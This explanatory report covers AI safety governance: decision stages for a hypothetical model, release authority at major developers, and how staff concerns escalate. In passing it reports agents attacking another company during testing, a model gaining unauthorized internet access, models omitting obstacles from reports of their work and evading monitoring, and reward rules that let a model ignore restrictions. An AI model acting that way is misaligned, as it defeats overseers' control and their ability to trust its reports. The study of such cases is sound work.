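# How AI developers and deployers make decisions about safety

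## What is a safety decision, and when is one made?

A safety decision in artificial intelligence (AI) is any choice, including a failure to choose, that affects how likely or how serious harm from an AI system is. Companies face such choices when they pick the data a system learns from, test it, give it permission to act, put it on sale or hear that it has caused harm. Governments have begun to regulate some of these choices, but the companies that build the most advanced systems still have wide discretion over most of them. Much of what makes a system safe or dangerous is determined before launch, in engineering choices that few outsiders see, or afterward, when customers are using it, although public attention tends to focus on the launch itself.

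### Developers, deployers and agents

A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployer is a firm that uses AI systems in its own operations or products, such as a bank that screens loan applications with AI. Deployers usually buy their models from a developer. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. A company can be both. For example, OpenAI is also a deployer when its engineers write code with an OpenAI model.

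The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. The same model can therefore be safer in one product than in another.

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. For example, a shop's chatbot can explain the refund rules, while a refund agent looks up the order, pays the money back and writes to the customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that because agents act, people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake takes effect.

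Two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment form a multi-agent system. Suppose the refund agent takes its instructions from a second agent that reads complaints, while a third reorders stock based on what customers return. One misread complaint then produces both a wrong refund and a wrong order. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that the risks of multi-agent systems differ from those of single agents, and that work on single agents will not necessarily address them.

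### The life of one model

A hypothetical developer is planning a new model, Marlow, mainly for software work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides a model's life into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, release, and monitoring with updates. Marlow's case also includes planning before these stages and retirement after them. In practice, stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing.

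In January the leadership fixes Marlow's purpose, budget and launch month. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats planning as a key step in managing risk, because it determines which harms get attention, what counts as success and how much risk the company will accept. Promising a September launch before anyone has worked out how long testing takes is also a safety decision, though perhaps nobody in the room would call it one, because the testers will get only the weeks that remain.

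In February, a data team chooses what Marlow will learn from. It can keep papers on dangerous viruses, which would help honest biologists, or filter them out. Pre-training, the first phase, in which a model picks up patterns from its data, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so if a manager regrets the choice in August, starting again would be expensive.

Before that run begins, someone also has to judge whether the company can protect the finished model from theft. At least one developer, Anthropic, has delayed a run over security. Its spokesperson cited delays to the pre-training of a recent model, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios.

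Post-training then shapes Marlow's behaviour, largely through rewards. Software scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scores well. An engineer writes a rule that gives Marlow a point for every program it repairs but doesn't penalise it for ignoring a restriction along the way. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the general problem that a model can score well and still not behave as the researchers expected, because the score misses what they wanted. That engineer has probably affected Marlow's safety more than some of the executives who will vote on its launch.

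By June the evaluation team has to choose its tests and how long to spend on them, and it settles on forty tests and three weeks. A test measures behaviour only in the situations the evaluators picked, as Exame also points out, so the team will launch without evidence about any situation it leaves out. More weeks would help only up to a point, since an agent's behaviour in real use is hard to predict from any prior testing.

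The same team decides how to isolate the tests. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a system can reach. A tight sandbox takes longer to build and resembles the real world less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models, and it removed live internet access from the environments where it trains its most advanced ones. This account comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that summarised a policy document OpenAI published on 18 November.

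In July Marlow's developer lets its engineers use the model. This is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model, often before public release. It can carry more risk than testing because staff may connect the model to the company's code, messages and infrastructure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this step "appears absent" for the most advanced systems. Some rules have followed, including a California law that requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found outside oversight limited. It calls for developers to disclose what such models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who governs their use.

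The question has become more pressing because Mills reports that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently. That would remove the release decision but leave every earlier decision in place. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, telling her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Marlow reaches the release meeting in September, when its developer makes the go/no-go decision, the formal choice to proceed or hold back. The developer has already made seven choices by then, about the plan, the data, the start of the run, the reward rule, the tests, the isolation of those tests, and staff use. The people at the meeting can still refuse the release, delay it, or sell Marlow to a few customers with its tools switched off. If they need results from tests that nobody ran, they have to delay the release to get them.

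After release, other firms make some of the safety decisions. A haulage company that builds three agents on Marlow must decide whether they may pay invoices without a person's approval. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) recommends "least privilege", meaning that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. It has developers build in checks on the agent's tools, deployers decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies supply isolated environments to run the agent in. Each can omit a safeguard because it believes another has provided it.

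Marlow's developer chooses what to monitor, who reads the alerts at night and who may switch the model off. OpenAI says it can stop further output from its own research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Even a fast shutdown depends on someone who has permission to use the switch and is willing to do so.

In November, one of the haulage company's agents pays a fraudulent invoice. The developer must now decide whom to tell: this customer, every customer, a regulator, its competitors, or the public. Each time it updates Marlow, it must also decide whether to repeat the June tests. When it retires the model, it chooses how much notice to give firms that depend on it and whether to delete it or store it securely. If the developer had published Marlow's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, it could not have withdrawn them.

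In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI made separate safety decisions about training and release. On 20 September a model in training gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November the company released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who followed only the releases would have missed the halt in training and the rebuilding of the test environments.

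### Four ways an outcome arises

Marlow's choices were not all choices in the same sense. An outcome that matters for safety can come about in four ways, which a public swimming pool can illustrate. This classification is original to this report.

- In a deliberate decision, someone with authority sees the options and chooses between them. The pool's manager reads that a pump is failing, weighs a week's closure against opening to half the usual number of swimmers, and closes.
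- A decision by default stands because nobody ever questioned an existing setting, habit or schedule. The chlorine alarm goes off at the level that the factory chose ten years ago.
- An accidental outcome results from an error, and nobody intended or noticed it at the time. A caretaker types the wrong month into a calendar, and the pool goes five weeks without a water test.
- In a non-decision, the issue never reaches the people who could decide it, because someone keeps it off the agenda or it falls off. The lifeguards all know about a blind spot at the deep end. Their manager waves away anything that costs money, so the town council never hears of it.

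These call for different remedies. Somebody should ask whether the alarm's setting is right, and a second person should check the calendar. More vigilance would not fix the blind spot, because the people there already know about it but have no way to raise it with the council. Political theorists have studied this problem, also under the name "non-decision". An outcome can also move from one category to another. Once the manager has looked at the alarm's setting and left it alone, the setting is a deliberate decision, whether or not it is a good one.

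A single meeting can produce both a deliberate decision and a default one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. They observe that a company that never states how much risk it will tolerate still sets that level implicitly through the safeguards it picks. A committee may choose a filter carefully and, in doing so, set a level of risk that no member has considered.

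Four questions help to judge whether a safety decision was made. Did anyone see the option? Did someone with authority make the choice? Did anyone record the reasons? Could the answer have been no?

Marlow's calendar would show the same three weeks of testing whether they came from a decision, a default or a non-decision. They were a decision if the head of evaluation asked for six weeks and an executive read the request and chose three, because somebody saw the option and somebody with authority chose. They were a default if the previous model got three weeks and the team copied the old calendar without anyone seeing the option or choosing. They were a non-decision if the head of evaluation wanted six weeks but knew better than to ask.

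A company can make a deliberate decision without writing it down, but then nobody can later separate the reasons people had at the time from the ones they found afterwards. The hardest question to answer is whether the company could have said no. A meeting held after the company has announced a release date and signed contracts may follow every step of the process even though only one answer is possible. The best sign that a company can say no is that it has done so. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that it can delay one version, but doesn't show whether it could abandon a model for good.

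### What outsiders can know

Answering those questions requires knowing what happened inside the organization, and outsiders know little about that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models is limited, particularly for models used internally. It acknowledges that trade secrets justify withholding some of this information.

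Company reports supply the most detail. A system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model, can contain results that embarrass the developer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi reviewed OpenAI's November 2026 card and credited the company with reporting some of these results plainly. According to the card, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading one form of monitoring in some tests. But the developer is reporting on itself, and it chooses the tests, the wording and the publication date. A table of results also leaves out how people at the company debated them. Written policies may not match practice either, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring.

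Anonymous staff can describe what no company would publish. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources for her account of unreleased models that many employees think are unsafe to release. That number is good evidence that the debate exists, but we cannot tell from it what share of the staff holds each view, because outsiders do not know whom she approached or who declined, and her sources disagree among themselves. Some think that researchers can solve the control problem, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Readers also cannot check an unnamed source's job or motives. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Exame noted the same day that neither company had announced a general halt.

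Leaked messages are useful because people wrote them at the time of the decision and did not expect the public to read them. But the leaker chooses which messages to release. A heated written exchange may have ended in agreement on a call that nobody recorded, and a joke between colleagues can look bad in a newspaper.

People who publish a resignation essay sign their name to it and often give something up by doing so, so the essay is worth taking seriously as testimony about what they saw. It is poor evidence of what the staff think, because people who leave in protest are not a representative sample. Colleagues who find the company careful have no reason to write, and others who share the worry stay for the salary or because they hope to change things from within. The writer also knows only about their own team, and only up to their last day.

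Courts can compel evidence that journalists cannot, including internal emails and testimony under oath. But lawyers choose the exhibits to win a dispute that may concern contracts or shares, and safety comes up only where it helps one side. Outside investigators start from the question of harm, but if the company invited them, it may also decide which weeks, systems and people they see. They can then end up describing precisely what a model did while learning little about what managers knew.

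In interview studies, researchers ask many people the same questions and can compare firms. But they reach only people who are willing to talk, some of whom have signed confidentiality agreements. People who have watched a launch go badly also tend to remember their earlier doubts as firmer than they were.

Several reports of one event may also rest on a single source. Bloomberg reported the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, as did Japan Today in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, which attributes the delay to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Both relay what OpenAI said, so the Japan Today article adds detail but no independent confirmation. The second-hand accounts of the halt in training are not quite consistent. IT之家 reported that it lasted eleven days, which from 20 September would end around the start of October, but Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training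 had only recently resumed. OpenAI may have restarted training in steps, or one of the two outlets may have simplified the timeline.

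## Who has the authority to say yes or no?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model. A group of internal advisers examines the evidence first, and the board can reverse the decision. Other developers divide these powers differently, and some have published very little about who holds them.

### The route at OpenAI

The formal process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological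 threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it could create a new kind of danger, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

Suppose OpenAI had built Marlow, the hypothetical software model. OpenAI's staff would first run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. Staff would then send the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG could decide whether Marlow had crossed a threshold, or it could ask for a closer study, such as laboratory work by outside experts.

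If Marlow has reached High in cybersecurity, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work, and the residual risk that remains with them in place. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes, such as a narrower release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

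The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. It can reject the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG's participation, because the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who keeps objecting to launches therefore needs the people who want those launches to reappoint them. This gives members a reason to soften their advice, though it is not evidence that any have done so.

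The board is the last level of oversight, and its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board may also reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee's approval before launch, so a release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) likewise described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases.

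The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Altman was one of its four leaders at first, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, so he was advising the board on safety decisions that he also made as chief executive. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

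The approval process is less settled for internal deployment. The 2025 framework applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff will use if they are significant and substantially more capable than earlier systems. The SAG decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, one of the few questions on which it has the final word. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to customers. But it also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. That wording leaves open which cases the SAG will see and who settles the others.

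Some responsibilities follow from law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for serious risk, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Two boards may therefore oversee the same model under different definitions of serious harm, and neither document contains a procedure for resolving disagreements between the boards.

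The details may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's first model at the Critical level. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level.

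### Five other developers

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree to a release. The officer's duties, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The case for a release also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which elects some of its directors. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version that also changed its commitment to pause.

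Risk managers distinguish people who make decisions and are responsible for the resulting risk from people who advise and challenge the decision-makers. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which role the Responsible Scaling Officer was supposed to have. An officer with both roles would have to review their own decisions, such as whether to approve a launch.

Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability may go into general use only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has accepted the safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The framework gives three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. This is closer to a collective decision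 than OpenAI's arrangement, but the framework does not make clear which council would rule on a given model, or whether a senior executive at Google could overrule it. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

Stelling and colleagues' reading of the 2025 frameworks gives a partial picture of who decides at Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk, and it was the clearest of the twelve companies about who owns a risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though without clearly defined duties. Meta mentions a leadership team and promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not cover a model that only matched a dangerous rival. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks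 are "material and unjustifiable", but it is vague about who decides.

| Developer and date of policy | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025, with 2026 additions) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Yes, for significant new agents; since November 2026, a safety review before staff use |
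| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Evaluation staff, with expert feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, some of whose members the Trust elects | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | – | An "appropriate" governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | – | In part: some large deployments |
| Meta (2025) | – | A leadership team | – | In part: Meta stress-tests safeguards on some models it does not plan to release |
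| Microsoft (2025) | – | Designated senior executives | – | – |
| xAI (2025) | – | – | – | – |

The entries for Meta, Microsoft and xAI follow the summary by Stelling and colleagues, and a dash means there is no clear answer. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are the most detailed. Both companies' policies give the chief executive the decision or a share in it, and neither policy lets an outside body veto a launch. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to having a veto, but its power is in choosing directors.

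### What a governance score measures

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates developers' risk management. They took their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if a company's framework does not mention the practice, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, and two others reviewed them.

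Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median of all twelve companies was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the gap to 100% comes from lacking practices that some competitor has already adopted.

OpenAI states clearly that one person, the chief executive, makes the final go/no-go decision. It scored 75% for its go/no-go protocol, level with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and two others, on a criterion that measures how clearly a company states who decides and on what basis. It scored 0% for having a management committee that deals with risk. OpenAI does have a group that discusses risk, the SAG, but it only advises, and Stelling and colleagues treat advisory committees separately.

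Only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored well on the committee criterion, with 90%. It has a governance board that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also published their reasons for every score, with quotations, so readers can check them.

Scoring companies' published frameworks has limits that more careful scoring would not remove. Companies may not follow their own policies. In Stelling and colleagues' example, xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A high score also does not mean a procedure is any good, since a company may define a threshold precisely but set it too high to catch anything. A company that is careful in private but writes little down will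 score badly. Different raters also reach different results. In this study, Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looked beyond the published frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The largest gap in the evidence about authority is that documents list powers but cannot show whether anyone would dare to use them. A board that is allowed to reverse a launch gets credit for that power even if its members would never use it, so evidence of their willingness has to come from actual events.

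### What happened in practice

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board brought him back. Within five days he had returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

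Accounts differ on how far safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. Tech Brew, a newsletter that summarised a New Yorker investigation, reports that the directors accused Altman of deceiving them about safety protocols. The New Yorker drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI says a law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. According to Tech Brew, the review produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion against the evidence.

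Either way, the board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but could not enforce the dismissal. Its power depended on employees being willing to work for someone else and an investor being willing to stay. The episode is weaker evidence about a veto over one launch, because staff would have to wait a few weeks for a blocked model, not choose between their employer and its leader as they did when the board dismissed Altman. The New Yorker's account describes the present board as full of Altman's allies. If that is right, the power to reverse his decisions is weaker in practice than in the framework, even though the Safety and Security Committee is now formally independent.

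Contracts can also give authority to someone no safety framework mentions. In its founding charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer, and to assist it, if that developer came close to building human-level AI safely. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of his private notes, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, so his notes give one side of the matter, but he wrote them while he still worked at OpenAI.

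Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve important models before either company released them. According to press reports, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 with users in India before the board had approved it. This evidence calls for caution because it comes from press accounts rather than the board's own records. If the reports are correct, someone at Microsoft decided to run the test and nobody asked the board. In that case, the safeguard depended on companies submitting their own plans for approval, which they had a reason to avoid when they were in a hurry.

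A more recent dispute concerns the people who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report for the technology site The Next Web and the next day added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to OpenAI, separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

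Both sides describe senior staff who are each responsible for one subject, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. This matters for the go/no-go decision because some risks cross subjects. For example, a model that is good at hacking could switch off the monitoring that protects against its misuse in biology. A single team might notice that connection while writing its report. With separate leaders, Jain or the SAG may be the first to notice it, when the launch is already close. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published about two months before the reported change, still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose amendments.

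In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported (in an article reprinted by the Indian outlet DT Next) that, according to OpenAI employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and Altman was not closely involved. The employees spoke without authorisation, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, replied that OpenAI was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had slowed some of its development, but the article includes no response from him about who makes security decisions.

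This account is consistent with the framework, which lets Altman designate someone else to make the final decision. Brockman may hold that role for some models, though OpenAI does not publish who does. But choices about how closely to monitor a test, or how soon to fix a weakness, can determine how risky a model is when it reaches the SAG. People outside the formal route make many of those choices, and nobody has to sign off on the residual risk that each one leaves.

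### Should the chief executive have the final word?

There are good reasons to leave the decision with one person. Developers release models often and new evidence can arrive at any time, so decisions sometimes have to be quick. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, and a committee that had to agree unanimously could be too slow for it. The chief executive also controls resources. Under the framework, leadership provides the resources for safety work, so a chief executive who hears that a safeguard is weak can assign twenty engineers to it the same afternoon, while someone with only a veto can refuse but must wait for others to fix the problem.

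A single decision-maker also makes it clear who is responsible. If five committee members approve a launch, each may assume that another has studied the biology results. A veto-holder with no other responsibility for the company may also become too cautious, since few people will blame them for a model that never came out. Delaying a model can do harm, for example if hospitals could have used it to find weaknesses in their systems before criminals did.

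The main argument against giving the chief executive the final say is that he is also responsible for revenue, investors and the launch date. Even a careful chief executive therefore has many reasons to read unclear evidence favourably, and at OpenAI his office chooses the advisers who might correct him. Stelling and colleagues point out that independent oversight in other high-risk industries helps to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Clear responsibility also achieves little unless someone can hold him to account, and after November 2023 it is fair to doubt that OpenAI's board could. The staff accounts further weaken the case for his authority, because a chief executive who is not closely involved in security is accepting risks that he knows mainly through other people's summaries.

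Speed is a much stronger reason to let one person stop an AI system than to let one person launch it. When an agent is attacking another company's computers, minutes matter, and the chief executive should be able to halt it without asking anyone. A launch can usually wait a week, unless it is an update that repairs a fault in a model already on sale, because delay then leaves people exposed. A developer could therefore let its chief executive stop any system or release a repair without approval, but require a second person's consent before launching a model that has crossed a danger threshold.

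Anthropic's 2025 policy required two approvals. How much protection a second approval offers depends on who can dismiss the person giving it. A chief executive can pressure an officer who reports to them by raising the officer's future at the company, so the second approval would mean more if only the board, or a body like Anthropic's Trust, could remove the person who gives it.

Even independent directors can miss problems, because they see the tests that the company ran and the summaries that its staff wrote. They may meet only a few times a year and lack the technical knowledge to notice what is missing. An independent veto-holder would need their own access to the evaluators and enough time to use it. Even with these limits, a second consent is worth requiring for the most dangerous models, because it would probably delay a launch by only days or weeks, while the harm it might prevent,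 by OpenAI's own definition, runs to thousands of deaths. It is harder to judge how well such a veto would survive a real conflict, since in none of these cases did an independent body block a launch that a chief executive wanted.

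## How does a concern reach someone who can act on it?

The people who can stop a launch are rarely the first to notice a problem. An evaluator, an engineer or a security researcher outside the company is more likely to notice it first. Escalation means passing such a concern up to someone with more authority. This can take an afternoon, but a concern can also go years without reaching anyone who can act on it.

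### From a remark to the press

In June, a tester working on Marlow, the hypothetical software model, realises that nobody watches the test agents overnight. She can mention it to the colleague at the next desk. If that colleague runs the monitoring, the problem may be fixed within the hour. If not, the colleague has to pass the concern on to the right person, and there is no record of it.

A chat thread leaves a record and reaches more people. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, the OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni used one in the summer of 2026 to share an outside proposal for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable. About two dozen staff, including the company's chief scientist, could see his post. A thread works when somebody takes responsibility for answering it, but each of two dozen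 readers can assume that another will.

An e-mail to an executive brings the concern to a specific person who can act on it and who cannot easily claim later that they didn't know. It works only if the executive has time to read it and takes the sender seriously. It may also annoy the manager the sender skipped.

The reporting line runs through that manager. Each person along it can add authority and staff time, but must be willing to pass on bad news about their own project. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides another route, allowing any employee to report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which would let Marlow's tester check whether her point was still included. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI only 25% for its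 speak-up culture, because the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

An employee who wants to raise a concern directly with the board needs either a formal right to do so or a director's address. The concern also has to reach a director who can understand the technical point.

Outside bodies include regulators and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. They need access, expertise and company staff who feel free to talk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff might censor themselves in front of outside reviewers for reasons that include fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement and owning shares that gain value when a model launches. Its suggested remedies include anonymous surveys and a plain statement of what employees may tell a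 reviewer.

An employee can go to the press without anyone's permission and can reach every decision-maker at once. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about where the technology was heading, which drew lawmakers' attention. But the story has to make sense to outsiders, and the employee who tells it usually loses any influence inside the company. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes staff at leading developers who spoke in confidence for a report prepared for the US State Department. Many of them had concluded that they would probably lose their say in later decisions if they spoke publicly.

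### How much gets lost on the way

Suppose the tester's concern has to pass through four hand-offs, from her to her team lead, then to the head of evaluation, the head of safety and finally the chief executive. If each hand-off has an 80% chance of passing the concern on intact, the chance that it reaches the chief executive intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. More than half of such concerns would therefore be lost or distorted, even if every manager is fairly reliable and nobody suppresses anything. For example, the team lead might write "some gaps in overnight coverage", the head of evaluation might shorten that to "minor testing issues", and the head of safety might leave it off a full agenda.

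A second route with the same odds, such as a hotline to the board, would raise the chance that the concern arrives from 41% to 65%. The concern would then fail only if both routes failed, which happens 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%, of the time. Cutting the original route from four hand-offs to two would have about the same effect (64%), as would making each of the four 90% reliable (66%).

These percentages are invented, and the 65% holds only if the routes are independent. A hotline adds little if its reports go to the same head of safety. Two separate routes can also fail for a shared reason, such as everyone along both of them working towards a September launch. The calculation covers only whether the concern reaches an executive, who can still decide to do nothing about it.

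### What practitioners told interviewers

The most detailed research on how such concerns reach people who can act on them is a few years old, and most of it covers ethics and fairness in technology companies generally. The people studied worried about things like racial bias in a product or invasive tracking, and hardly any of them worked on the most advanced models.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations whose work touched on responsible AI. Of these, 21 lived in the United States. Fourteen worked on the subject alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. They most often described employers who acted only under pressure from the media or regulators. Many said that colleagues could treat the subject as taboo. Whether anyone listened to a concern often depended on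 the speaker's seniority and on a network of people who trusted them. One participant took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. At a workshop after the interviews, several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto a system.

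Three years later, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. These workers found product teams friendly but short of time before a launch. They also struggled because companies rewarded what they could measure. An intern recalled that his team had to prove that slowing a product down would save more money than it cost, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do that. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships through which ethics workers got things done. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

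Another interviewee left his company because he expected to have to report a serious problem just before a launch, and he saw "no protections in place" for himself. One director had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed, so such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A senior manager who doesn't hear about concerns can take that as a sign that the company is healthy, and so never decide whether to act.

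For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from people who build software of all kinds and interviewed 21 of them. It mattered a great deal how much of the company's purpose a concern called into question. One engineer reported a possible fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes. Several well-known accidents had already made everyone nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and traced the fault to a data-entry error. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending, but he saw no point in speaking up because the only remedy was to close the business. The engineers' private circumstances mattered too, since people with money worries or an insecure immigration status had more to lose by speaking up.

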